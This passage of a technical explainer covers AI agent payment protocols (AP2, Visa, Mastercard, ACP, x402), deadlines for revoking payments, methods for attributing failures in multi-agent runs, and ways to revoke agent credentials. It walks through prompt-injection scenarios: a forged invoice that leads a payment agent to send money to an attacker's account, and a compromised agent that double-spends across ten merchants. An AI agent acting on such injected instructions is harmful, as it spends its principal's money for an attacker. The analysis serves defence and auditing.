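A checker must treat any limit it does not recognise as failed. It can then return an error that brings the user back to approve the finished order in person. A merchant can also require this approval if it doubts that it can supply what the user wanted.

If Sarah's airline had required a mandate for redemptions, permission to watch fares would not have been enough to spend her miles. AP2 allows new kinds of payment instrument, so somebody could define one for miles, but the airline would also have to stop accepting a password alone. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that works with AP2, activates mandates only when both the merchant and the agent's platform support them, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*.

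### What an investigator can read from a mandate

The merchant receives the checkout mandate and can read what the agent bought. The credential provider and the processor receive the payment mandate, which contains the payee and the amount but only a hash of the order. This protects the user's privacy but may leave no single party with the whole record. In a dispute, somebody has to collect both mandates and both receipts and recalculate the hashes. AP2 leaves retrieval and retention to others, so an investigator with ten minutes may use them all looking for the party that has the rest of the record.

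An open mandate identifies the agent only by a public key, without naming it or its operator. From the key, an investigator can tell that the same agent, or somebody who stole its key, closed the mandate the user had signed. To contact the operator, the investigator needs a registry or other record that links the key to a company. AP2 leaves agent identification to the surrounding shopping protocol.

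Trevor Butterworth of Indicio, which sells identity software, argues that AP2 also fails to establish the real-world identity of the person behind the agent. He is right about the trust model in which the agent's provider signs. A credential from the user's bank gives much better evidence of identity, although someone else may have used it on Sarah's unlocked phone.

A joint report by the World Bank and the International Telecommunication Union, which Biometric Update summarises, recommends recording seven things about every grant of authority: the principal, the grantor, the agent, the permitted acts and their limits, the period of validity, the current status, and whether the agent may delegate further. An AP2 mandate can cover the first five fairly well. It has no field for current status, and the specification recommends a short lifetime for mandates but doesn't explain how to revoke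 one. The specification also leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another out of scope, so the mandate would not show Dana's chain from the orchestrator to the payment agent. The company could issue the mandate directly to the payment agent, but then nobody outside the company could tell that an orchestrator was involved.

### Where the checks can fail

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker. A compromised agent may choose a poor pair of sneakers, but it should not be able to spend more than $200 or pay a merchant not on the list. This is a sensible starting point, but the threat model is the designers' own, and they report no attack tests based on it.

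AP2's defence against double spending looks weaker than the rest. If a user accepts any of ten shops, an attacker could get the agent to order the same $199 sneakers from all ten at once. Each shop would receive a valid mandate and wouldn't know about the other nine orders, so the total could reach $1,990. AP2 requires the agent's ordinary software to wait for a signed rejection before it closes the same open mandate again. If the attacker controls that software too, the credential provider is in the best position to notice, because it releases the payment tokens. But AP2 allows the provider to reject overlapping mandates without requiring it to.

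The documentation is also inconsistent about units, which could cause expensive mistakes. It defines the amount limit as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples sets a maximum of 100.50. It gives no unit for the total budget, and its example is 1000.00. If one program writes Dana's limit of €5,000 as 500,000 cents and another reads it as euros, the payment agent may spend €500,000 on an invoice.

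### Visa, Mastercard, OpenAI and Stripe, and x402

Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, mainly to tell a merchant which agent is visiting its website. The protocol uses the signed web requests described earlier. The signature also covers the page and indicates whether the agent is browsing or paying, but the signature itself doesn't cover the basket or a spending limit. The agent can send information that helps the merchant recognise the customer. Unlike Visa's protocol, AP2 also covers what the user authorised, as Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive* explains.

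Mastercard Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token for one registered agent. The card issuer can then distinguish the agent's purchases from the cardholder's and block the token without blocking the card, which it couldn't do if both used the same card number. The token alone is poor evidence of what the customer asked for, so Mastercard has a separate framework for that, called Verifiable Intent. Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance's payments group, and Google has contributed AP2, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*.

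In the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe, the customer confirms the order inside an assistant such as ChatGPT. A payment company then issues a token for one merchant, with a maximum amount and an expiry time. The merchant can match the token to a particular checkout. But the customer signs nothing, so the evidence of consent depends on what the assistant's operator has recorded.

Coinbase designed x402 for software that pays for data or services, typically in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. A server answers the agent's request with a price and a payment address. The agent's wallet signs a transfer that includes the amount, the recipient, a time limit and a single-use number, and the agent repeats its request with the signed transfer attached. Anyone can later find the transfer on the blockchain, but the record doesn't show who controls the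 wallet or what the payment was for. AP2 can supply the permission that x402 lacks, and its developers provide sample code that pays through x402.

The table compares AP2 in version 0.2 with the other four as their owners introduced them in 2025.

| Protocol | Agent | Principal | Permission | Exact purchase | Who can see the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | A key, when the user is away | A user credential, or the provider's word | Signed limits or a signed order | Yes, through the hash | Merchant and payment side each see half |
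| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes | Only if the agent sends customer data | Browsing or paying | No | Merchant |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Yes, through the token | The cardholder, known to the issuer | Limits on the token | Not from the token alone | Card issuer and Mastercard |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The assistant's platform | The platform's customer | Merchant, maximum amount, expiry | The checkout, without a customer signature | Platform, merchant and payment company |
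| x402 | A wallet | Not identified | Signed amount, recipient and time limit | Only in the seller's own records | Seller; anybody for the transfer alone |

AP2 is the only one of the five that ties a customer's signed limits to an exact order, and it does so fully only if the customer has their own credential. Mastercard's token may be more useful for stopping an agent quickly, because the issuer can block the token without first collecting evidence from a merchant.

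### How much agents buy

All of this prepares for purchases by agents, which were still rare in late 2026. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* reports that Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween, and that agents booked about one in 635,000 of them (500 food orders and four rides). At Booking Holdings, traffic from language models accounted for less than 1% of room nights, according to PYMNTS's *United Blocks AI Agents as Airbnb and OpenAI Build Their Own*. Bastian called the volume at Delta "quite modest".

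Surveys suggest much more interest. PYMNTS found that 70% of consumers were interested in using agents to plan travel. O'Connell's *United is the first airline to ban bookings from Meta's AI agent* cites a Menlo Ventures survey in which 32% of AI users had let an agent act for them without a formal go-ahead. These figures don't measure payments, because an agent can plan a trip or act for somebody in many other ways without paying for anything. More than 60 firms supported AP2 at its launch, but that is also little evidence of how many payments use it.

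The low numbers may partly reflect the bans. JPMorgan Chase barred outside agents from customer accounts a month before United's decision, and Amazon blocks them too. The counts also leave out agents that companies didn't recognise. An assistant using a customer's password could pass for that customer, so the true figures are probably somewhat higher.

### How long a payment can be stopped

Stopping a payment prevents it from going through. Recalling a payment means asking for the money back after it has gone through. A dispute is a claim, under a card network's rules or the law, that the payer should not have to bear the loss. The three have very different deadlines, and only stopping the payment is certain to keep the money from reaching the recipient.

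| Payment | Last moment to stop it | Recall | Dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Before the merchant captures the payment | The merchant can issue a refund | Commonly up to 120 days |
| Ordinary euro transfer | When the bank receives the order; later only if the bank agrees | The bank can ask for the money back | Up to 13 months if the payment was unauthorised |
| Instant euro transfer | When the bank receives the order; the money arrives within 10 seconds | As above | As above |
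| Stablecoin transfer | Before the network confirms it, often within seconds | Only if the recipient sends it back | No built-in procedure |

Card payments have two stages. At authorisation, the card issuer reserves the money. At capture, the merchant claims it, often when it ships the goods. The merchant can cancel the authorisation before capture. This may leave hours or days to stop the payment, but the cardholder depends on the merchant's help. After capture, the cardholder can open a dispute with the issuer, which may return the money even if the merchant objects.

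Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payer cannot revoke a transfer order once the bank has received it, unless the bank agrees. An ordinary transfer can take until the end of the next business day to reach the recipient's bank, so the sending bank may still be able to hold it back. Under the EU's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024, an instant transfer must reach the recipient's account within ten seconds. After that, a recall is only a request, and a fraudster will usually try to move the money on before anyone requests it back.

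A confirmed stablecoin transfer is at least as hard to undo. Some issuers can freeze the coins at the recipient's address, which stops the recipient from spending them but does not return them to the payer.

The bank accepted Dana's payment at 14:12:08. Suppose somebody notices at 14:20 that the account is wrong. If the bank sent an instant transfer, the money arrived more than seven minutes ago. If it sent an ordinary transfer, a phone call quoting the reference 77310 might still stop it.

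### A valid mandate for the wrong account

An AP2 mandate would probably not have warned anyone before 14:12:08. Suppose Dana's bank accepts mandates for transfers and supplier B signs its €4,800 order, but the account number still arrives by email, as it often does with invoices. Dana signs an open payment mandate in the morning, and the payment agent closes it.

| Check | Dana's open mandate | The agent's closed mandate | Result |
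|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | Supplier A, B, C or D | Supplier B | Passed |
| Amount | Up to €5,000 | €4,800 | Passed |
| Payment instrument | The company's bank account | The company's bank account | Passed |
| Expiry | 17:00 | Signed at 14:12 | Passed |
| Receiving account | No field | No field | Not checked |

AP2 describes a payee by an identifier, a name and, optionally, a website. This is usually enough for card payments, because the merchant's processor already knows where to send the merchant's money. But in a bank transfer, the account number determines who gets paid. Here that number is in the payment order, outside the signed mandate, so the €4,800 goes to the account ending 0417 even though all the signatures are genuine. AP2's documentation still lists such transfers as future work, so the gap may well close.

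The company could work around this in two ways. Supplier B could include its account number in the order it signs, and the payment software could refuse any other account. AP2 also lets its users define new limits, so Dana's mandate could require the account on file. The closed mandate would then need an account field, and the bank would have to compare that field with the transfer order. A bank that did not recognise the new limit would have to reject the mandate, which is inconvenient but safe.

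A check that many banks already make is likely to help sooner. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer to compare the recipient's name with the name on the account before a payer makes a transfer. If a transfer names supplier B but goes to a stranger's account, the check should return a mismatch. The payer can still go ahead, and a business can opt out of the check when it submits payments in batches. The company should therefore leave the check on and have its gateway, rather than the payment agent, refuse every transfer without a match. A fraudster with an account in a similar name might still get through.

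The company can also give itself more time to revoke a transfer by scheduling it for a later day. AP2's payment mandate has an optional execution date, and under the Payment Services Directive a payer can revoke a transfer scheduled for a later day until the end of the business day before that date. If the payment agent had dated the €4,800 transfer for the next business day, the company would have had the rest of the afternoon to compare the account with its supplier file, and supplier B would have been paid a day later.

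## Finding the cause when several agents contributed

Even a complete record of the €4,800 payment is not enough to determine what caused it. Someone outside the company's systems altered the email, the invoice agent took the false account number from it in step 3, and the payment agent sent the money in step 7.

Researchers mostly define a cause by what would have happened otherwise. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call an agent's mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned a failed run into a successful one. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run that results if somebody corrects agent $i$'s action at step $t$, keeps the earlier steps and lets the later ones follow from the correction. The mistake is decisive if

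$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If several mistakes are decisive, the earliest counts as the cause.

In Dana's case, the invoice agent, the orchestrator and the payment agent could each have compared the account number with the supplier file, and any one of these checks would have saved the money. The rule picks the invoice agent because it acted first. This is only a convention, though a sensible one for repairs. The invoice agent may not have made a mistake, since it copied the number correctly and went wrong only if its job included checking the number. The email cannot be the answer because the definition covers only the actions of agents in the system.

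### Valid credentials and a stranger's wish

Suppose the altered invoice also contained the line "a deposit of €3,000 is due to the same account today", and the payment agent paid that too. This would be a prompt injection, in which an attacker gets agents to use their valid credentials for the attacker's purposes. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* traces all the attacks it reviewed on agents' tools to one cause, which it calls "principal trust inversion". This means, roughly, that the agent trusts outside content as it should trust only its principal.

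*AttriGuard* (2026) attributes a tool call to its cause by classifying it as "intent-supported" if the user's task justifies it, or "observation-driven" if it depends on untrusted content for more than evidence and details. The €3,000 deposit is observation-driven because nothing in Dana's task calls for it. The €4,800 payment is harder to classify because Dana did want supplier B paid, and an invoice is supposed to supply details such as the account number. This kind of check would probably let the payment through.

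One way to tell whether a passage caused an action or merely came before it is to remove the passage and see what changes. *CausalArmor* (2026) does this just before a tool call. It leaves out one passage at a time, uses a separate model to measure how much each omission reduces support for the call, and cleans any passage whose influence looks suspicious. It can test all the omissions in one batch. But the cleaning step removes malicious instructions and preserves facts, so a false account number, which looks like a fact, would probably survive.

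*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) reports more direct evidence that injected text drives what an agent does. Altering the model's internal activity at the injected passage, or just before the action, cut the attack success rate by 50 to 56 percentage points, while altering it at a random position changed the rate by about one point. In a separate test with six tools, the same technique reduced the use of malicious details in tool calls from 88.2% to 12.4% and barely affected the use of legitimate ones. A company that uses another provider's model through an API cannot do this because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

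### Tracing data from source to action

An investigator can often find the email without analysing any model:

1. Take the harmful detail from the action, here the account number in step 7.
2. Search the outputs of earlier steps for the same number. It appears in the orchestrator's order in step 6 and in the invoice agent's result in step 3.
3. Repeat the search from each match until the number enters from outside, in this case from the email of 14:10.

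Searching for a value works well when it is long and unusual, such as an account number, but badly for "€4,800", which may appear on several invoices. The search fails if an agent reformats a number or calculates a new one. Tagging the number with its source would make the search unnecessary.

Masking values in logs can also make the search miss links. *TraceCompiler* (2026) matched values in logs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps whose logs hide login tokens. Matching found no links through those tokens until the experiment replayed the calls in the simulator and recovered the real values. It then found 563 links in 168 runs, all through login tokens, so the result doesn't show how well the method traces account numbers. But Dana's company could easily create the same problem by masking account numbers for privacy. Replacing each account number with its own keyed code, used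 wherever that number appears, would hide the number and still allow matching.

### Running the task again with one step changed

Replay tests a suspected cause directly. For Dana's payment, it would work like this:

1. The company restores the state of the task just before the step in question, including the supplier file as it was that afternoon, and connects the agents to a test copy of the bank.
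2. It keeps everything before that step exactly as recorded.
3. It changes one thing, for example the account number in the email.
4. It lets the agents carry out all later steps again and checks where the money goes.
5. It repeats the run several times, because a language model can respond differently to the same input.

*CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model suggest several small corrections for each step, and holds a step responsible if at least one of them turns failure into success. This rule can blame a step that didn't cause the failure when agents behave differently from run to run. Suppose the unchanged system fails again in 80% of reruns. If five corrections that make no difference are tested once each, the chance that at least one run succeeds anyway is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%.

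*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) avoids this by comparing how often the outcome occurs with and without the change, although the evidence for its accuracy comes from synthetic cases. Invented results for Dana's payment show what such a comparison could reveal:

| Change | Wrong account in 20 reruns |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Correct account number in the email | 0 |
| Invoice agent compares the number with the supplier file | 1 |
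| Orchestrator requests an account check | 2 |
| Payment agent refuses accounts not on file | 0 |
| Orchestrator words its order differently | 20 |

Four changes prevent nearly all the losses, and the wording of the order is irrelevant. But we cannot tell from the results which of the four is the "real" cause. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark that scores diagnoses by replay, makes the same distinction by giving credit for an intervention that works, even if it doesn't address the earliest cause. A working intervention may well be enough for a company that wants to prevent the next loss.

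If the company reruns the entire task from the beginning, the steps before the change may also come out differently, and it cannot tell which difference changed the outcome. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) discusses this risk of drift, though nobody seems to have reported how often it occurs. The paper also points out that several methods define causes by replay but never run one, and instead have a language model read the log and reason about what would have happened.

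### Asking a model to read the log

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested how well this works on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer real-world questions. Software generated 126 of the systems, whose runs have at most ten steps. The other is Magentic-One, a hand-built system whose 58 runs have up to 130 steps. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, which took them 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled those by discussion.

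The main tests used the language model GPT-4o in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The accuracies below are averages over both kinds of system, and over tests where GPT-4o was and wasn't given the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step | Tokens per hand-built run |
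|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% | 87,720 |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% | 34,659 |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% | – |

The two figures that people usually quote, 53.5% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% in identifying the step, come from different methods. Reading the whole log at once was the best method for identifying the agent but was worse than guessing for identifying the step. On the longest runs, all three methods had a step accuracy close to zero. Over many runs, however, each method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. This can help a company decide which agent to improve, but it doesn't establish which agent misdirected a particular payment.

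An answer can also name the right agent but give the wrong explanation. In a later test on the hand-built runs, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.77% of cases but the right step in only 6.90%. If Dana's company relied on such an answer to fix the agent's instructions, it could easily change the wrong one.

Results have improved a lot since then. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DuoTrace, which learns what successful runs look like and passes the most unusual 20% of steps, with their neighbours, to a language model. *ReCast* (2026) learns to rank steps by how likely they are to be the cause. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the best overall result on Who&When among these methods. The table also includes two methods tested for comparison in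 the DuoTrace paper: a plain request to GPT-5, and FAMAS, which looks for differences between repeated runs of the same task.

| Method | Correct agent, all runs | Correct step, all runs | Correct step, short runs | Correct step, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, plain request | 44.6% | 16.3% | 18.3% | 12.1% |
| FAMAS | 57.6% | 29.3% | 23.8% | 41.4% |
| ReCast | – | – | 45.4% | 33.3% |
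| DuoTrace with CORRECT, a log-reading method | 72.3% | 50.0% | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| DeFA with the model GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% | – | – |

FAMAS did best on the hand-built system, with 24 correct answers compared with 18 for DuoTrace. This suggests that new runs add useful evidence when a log is too long to read reliably, but the evidence is weak because the lead is small and test conditions vary between papers.

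DeFA first maps which earlier results each step used, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. A browsing agent retrieved the right table in step 12, an assistant overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in step 16, and the system gave the wrong count in step 19. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the cause, because the assistant already had the information it needed from the table.

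DeFA found the right step in 80.3% of 300 text runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. Most of the increase probably comes from the benchmark, which creates failures by replaying the start of a run exactly and inserting one error. Such errors seem easier to spot. The same model found 69.7% of them by simply reading the whole log at once, compared with 17.9% on the original benchmark.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that step accuracy can also mislead because a method can score well by learning where in a log the labelled errors tend to be. The paper therefore reports only the gain over a guess based on position. It also cites studies that consider the task of labelling a single step ill-posed, because a failure may have several causes. Even if DeFA's agent accuracy carried over to real companies, an operator who relied on it would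 pick the wrong agent in 28% of cases.

### Asking about one action at a time

These methods all start from a failure, but Dana's run ended with a paid invoice and no error. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, from September 2026, starts from one action and a question about it. The answer to "Which step supplied the account number?" should be the email, and the answer to "Which rule allowed the payment?" should be Dana's grant. A method that returns only the most important step cannot answer both questions.

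The method uses small open models to analyse the log, so it does not need access to the model that acted:

1. Software describes an alternative to the real action that leaves out the detail in question, for example going ahead without committing to this account number.
2. A small model reads the history and gets a choice between the real action and the alternative. Software measures how strongly the model favours the real one, then swaps the option labels, repeats the measurement and takes the average.
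3. The software calculates how sensitive this preference is to each token $i$ (a word or part of a word) in the history. Call this sensitivity $a_i$.
4. It gives more weight to tokens related to the question, using $w_i = a_i\, e^{R_i/\lambda}$. Here $R_i$ measures the similarity between the token and the question, and a smaller $\lambda$ makes similarity count for more.
5. It adds up the weights in each step, divides by the square root of the number of tokens so that long steps do not win by length alone, and ranks the steps.

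Three small models each rank the steps. If they agree on the top step, the method selects it. Otherwise, another language model chooses among the steps that any small model ranked in its top three. Each small model needs two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas methods that repeatedly remove parts of the history need about 41 to 64 forward passes.

The accompanying benchmark has 1,396 questions about simulated customer service and AgentDojo tasks, covering the rule behind an action, the origin of a detail, the spread of an error and the source of unsafe behaviour. On 1,041 test questions, the three-model system found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large models given the question directly. The system took 7.39 seconds per question on one graphics processor, while the large commercial models took 10.54 to 36.85 seconds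 over their interfaces. One small model alone took 2.82 seconds and was right 57.3% of the time. Because the hardware differed, these times show how long a user would wait but not which method needs less computation.

The system recovered the exact set of steps between source and action in only 30% of cases, so it may find the email but get the steps from it to the payment wrong. It is more reliable for shortlisting sources, since the best small model put the right source among its top five in 87% of cases. On Who&When, without any training for that task, the system found the decisive step in 23.8% of short runs and 15.5% of hand-built ones, well below the specialised methods. According to the paper, its traces describe the visible history and do not assign responsibility.

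### When only the text is left

Sometimes there is no log. Suppose Dana's company has only a report that several agents wrote together, and the report falsely states that supplier B has changed its bank details. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing, which adds a hidden statistical signal to each agent's text as the agent writes it.

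A language model chooses each token from many candidates, each with its own probability. Each agent has its own key. Software uses the key and the preceding few tokens to shuffle the list of candidates, then slightly raises some probabilities and lowers others in a pattern that belongs to that agent. One word reveals nothing, but over a longer passage the favoured tokens appear more often than chance would allow. An auditor who has all the keys calculates a score $x_j(a)$ for how well token $j$ fits agent $a$'s pattern, and averages it over a window of $w$ tokens:

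$$f(t,a) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t}^{t+w-1} x_j(a)$$

The agent with the highest average score probably wrote that stretch of text, and a lasting change in the scores marks the point where another agent took over.

In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Language models guessing from the text alone stayed below 33%. However, identifying who caused a failure is harder than identifying who wrote a passage. When Nian, Cao and colleagues gave marked Who&When transcripts to the three log-reading methods, the methods named the responsible agent in 33.13% to 54.16% of cases. When the agents' names were removed, accuracy fell to between 21.51% and 24.45% with the signal, and to between 0% and 4.17% without it. The signal therefore makes up for much of the missing information, but the methods still failed to name the responsible agent in more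 than three quarters of cases.

The signal also depends on every agent's cooperation, and heavy rewriting erodes it. The tests did not cover attackers who forge or suppress it. Payment orders are particularly unsuited to such a signal. *TRACE* (2026) explains that logs usually keep an agent's actions rather than its exact text, and that many actions leave little room for choice. Changing an account number to carry the signal, for example, would send the money elsewhere.

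Other designs put the signal into an agent's choice of actions. *TrajMark* (2026) does this for coding agents, using a secret key that the marking service shares with the verifier. Anyone with the key can produce a valid mark for any label, so the mark would be weak evidence in a dispute between the service and the verifier.

### How long the methods take

The bank accepted Dana's payment one second after the gateway logged it. The times below are rough estimates unless marked in the table as measurements.

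| Method | Time | Could it inform a stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Source tags or value matching | Milliseconds | Yes, before the payment leaves |
| Removing passages before a tool call | Probably up to a few seconds | Yes, if the gateway waits for the result |
| Query-conditioned attribution | 2.8 to 7.4 seconds (measured) | Yes, if the gateway holds the payment |
| A model reading the log | Seconds for one request; probably minutes for methods with many requests | Only for payments with a longer deadline |
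| Replay with one change | Minutes with a test copy ready; days if somebody has to build one | Rarely for this payment, but often for the next |
| Implicit execution tracing | Seconds for the calculation, possibly days to obtain the text and keys | Rarely |
| Experts reading the log | About 27 minutes per run in Who&When (measured) | Only for payments with a longer deadline |

The estimate for replay assumes each rerun has five steps that take four seconds each. The six rows of invented results above would need 120 reruns, which would take 40 minutes one after another or two minutes on 20 copies of the system.

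The fastest methods need not slow the agents down much. In tests, Nian and colleagues report in *Auditable Agents*, checking an action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. A gateway with a record of the account number's source can hold any payment whose number came from an email and does not match the supplier file.

Some monitors estimate the risk of failure while a task is still running. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested such monitors on four benchmarks. On web-browsing tasks, one monitor assigned a failure risk of 0.51 to runs in which the agent had entered an unsuitable search query, on average a quarter of the way through. A risk estimate like this could justify a pause, but it only shows that such queries are correlated with failure. The query may have caused the failure, or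 the agent may have searched badly because something had already gone wrong.

### Dividing responsibility among joint causes

Naming one responsible agent is often arbitrary. The payment went astray because somebody altered the email and nothing checked the account, and either one alone would have been harmless. Nian and colleagues therefore suggest recovering the relevant part of the network of interactions, instead of a single chain, when a result comes from joint behaviour.

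Removing causes one at a time to measure their effects can give misleading results when the causes interact. Suppose the false account number appears in both the email and an attached PDF, and either is enough to mislead the invoice agent. Removing only one changes nothing, so neither seems to matter. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, addresses this by averaging the effect of adding each cause over every order in which the causes could be added.

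| Situation | Effect of removing one cause | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| False number in the email and the PDF; either is enough | 0 for each | ½ for each |
| Altered email and missing account check; both are necessary | 1 for each | ½ for each |

*Causal Agent Replay* uses Shapley values for interacting steps, and *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, a 2026 survey, describes them as a way to detect redundancy and synergy. But the shares are equal in both rows, even though the company has to deal with both sources in the first row and can fix either problem in the second. An investigator should therefore report the effect of removing each cause along with its share.

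Hu and colleagues go further and propose dividing responsibility among the people and organisations behind the agents. They define the causal contribution of party $p$ to a harm $\omega$ in run $\tau$ as

$$\kappa(p) = \Pr[\omega \mid \tau] - \Pr[\omega \mid \tau_{-p}]$$

where $\tau_{-p}$ is the same run with $p$'s relevant decisions neutralised. A party's responsibility is proportional to $\kappa$ if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or monitoring, bear whatever remains, so that all the shares add up to 1. The main argument for such a division is that nobody whose contribution was real and foreseeable can escape responsibility by pointing to the complexity of the system.

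Suppose an outside developer built the invoice agent, and 95% of reruns send the money to the wrong account. That rate would fall to 35% if the developer had made the agent compare account numbers with the supplier file, or to 5% if Dana's company had added an account check at its gateway. Each party's contribution is the reduction its check would have made, which is 0.60 for the developer and 0.90 for the company. The contributions add up to 1.5 because either party could have prevented many of the same losses.

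If both could have foreseen the fraud, their shares must be in the ratio 2 to 3. They could bear 40% and 60%, leaving nothing for institutions, or 30% and 45%, leaving institutions 25%. The formula does not determine the institutions' share, so somebody still has to decide it. The person who altered the email has no share, because the scheme covers only parties that develop, deploy or maintain part of the system.

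A more basic objection is that a causal share is not blame. If Dana had never let agents pay invoices, this payment would not have happened, so her decision has a contribution of 0.95. Yet she may have followed company policy in every respect. Hu and colleagues add foreseeability because they accept that causal contribution alone is insufficient. But that does not clear Dana, since anyone who works in purchasing can foresee a forged invoice. Her blame depends on whether she did what her job required, which reruns cannot establish. Legal fault also depends on duty and contract.

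Hu and colleagues leave such judgements to people, who would decide in advance how much weight to give factors such as standards, professional duties and regulation. Their own example depends heavily on these judgements. They trace the unsuitable search query to an add-on developer who failed to specify limits on searching, but the monitor detected only the query, not why the agent entered it. Dana's company and the developer could avoid part of that argument by agreeing in their contract who must check account numbers. Without such an agreement, dividing the responsibility could take months, and by then it would be too late to stop the payment.

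## Stopping the right agent without stopping everything

Dana's company can work out who is to blame later, but at 14:12 it has to stop €4,800 from leaving. Broader interventions usually require more knowledge and interrupt more legitimate work.

| Intervention | What must be known | What else it stops | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one call | The call's details and the rule it breaks | Later steps that need the result | Gateway or receiving service |
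| Hold one call for approval | The call's details and a reason for doubt | Steps that wait for the result | Gateway, or a service that offers holds |
| End one agent's session | The session number | That copy's other tasks | Receiving service, identity server or operator |
| Withdraw one branch of delegated authority | The link in the chain and the agents that depend on it | Legitimate work under the same link | Whoever delegated, or an administrator |
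| Disable the principal's grant | The principal and the grant | Everything agents do under that grant | Principal or administrator |
| Shut down the deployment | The deployment and its operator | Every copy, for every principal | Operator or hosting company |
| Reverse the effect | The earlier state and everything that has changed since | Possibly legitimate later changes | Whoever controls the affected system, sometimes only with the recipient's consent |

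A mismatch between the account number and the supplier file is reason enough to refuse or hold a tool call. Surapani and colleagues favour authorising each tool call separately over granting broad permission at the start. In Besanson's simulated procurement task, checks before each action let through no violations of hard rules in 50 runs, provided the rules were exact. Errors deliberately introduced into the checks let violations through in proportion.

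### An agent with an unknown operator

Suppose an agent logs in to supplier B's customer portal and cancels 40 orders in a minute. The staff don't know who sent it, but the portal gives every login a session number, so they can end the session at once. They should also keep the session's records, which they will need to find the operator.

If the agent logs in again, the staff can block the account it uses, although this also locks out the customer who owns the account. An agent with several stolen accounts can keep coming back until its operator or hosting company shuts it down. A signed request would lead the staff to the operator's internet domain. Without a signature, they may have only a network address, and the hosting company would have to identify which of its customers was using it. Finding the operator this way could take days, compared with seconds to end the session.

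Revoking sessions inside one company can have the same weakness. On Amazon's cloud service, AWS, programs can get temporary credentials by taking on a role, a named set of permissions. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that blocks every session begun before the click or within about 30 seconds after it. Everyone using the role loses access, but sessions started later work normally. If Dana's three agents shared a role, the button would interrupt all three, and the faulty one could regain access about half a minute later by starting a new session.

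### Expiry, checks and pushed signals

Revoking an agent's credential has no effect until the services the agent calls stop accepting it. The simplest method is to wait for the credential to expire. Until then, a service that checks only the signature and expiry time will keep accepting it. If a credential lasts an hour and the company revokes it at a random moment, the agent can use it for another 30 minutes on average.

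*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers tokens that last five minutes. This cuts the average time left before a token expires to two and a half minutes, but an agent that works for eight hours then needs 96 tokens instead of eight one-hour tokens. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* reports that when the company tried shorter lifetimes, they made services less reliable without eliminating the risk.

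A service can instead check with the issuer on every call that the token is still valid, which is called introspection. This nearly closes the gap but adds a network trip to each call. The service also needs a rule for when the issuer doesn't respond. If Dana's bank refuses payments in that case, an outage at the issuer stops all purchasing, but if it accepts them, an attacker who can block the connection can keep using a revoked token.

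Introspection works only if the issuer has a record of the revocation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) standardised a request that a program can send to the authorisation server to invalidate a token. Under a late draft of that standard, edited by Lodderstedt, invalidation should be immediate, although some servers may be notified later than others.

With pushed signals, the issuer informs services as soon as something changes. The OpenID Shared Signals Framework specifies how to deliver such messages, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) specifies what they contain. If Dana's bank supported both, the company could end one payment agent's session like this:

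1. The bank subscribes to security events from the company's identity server.
2. An administrator revokes the session of payment agent copy 4.
3. The identity server signs a "session revoked" message with the session's identifier and sends it to the bank. The message can include the time of the revocation, which later helps the company measure the delay.
4. The bank checks the signature and marks the session as ended.
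5. When copy 4 makes its next call, the bank refuses it, even though the token has not expired.

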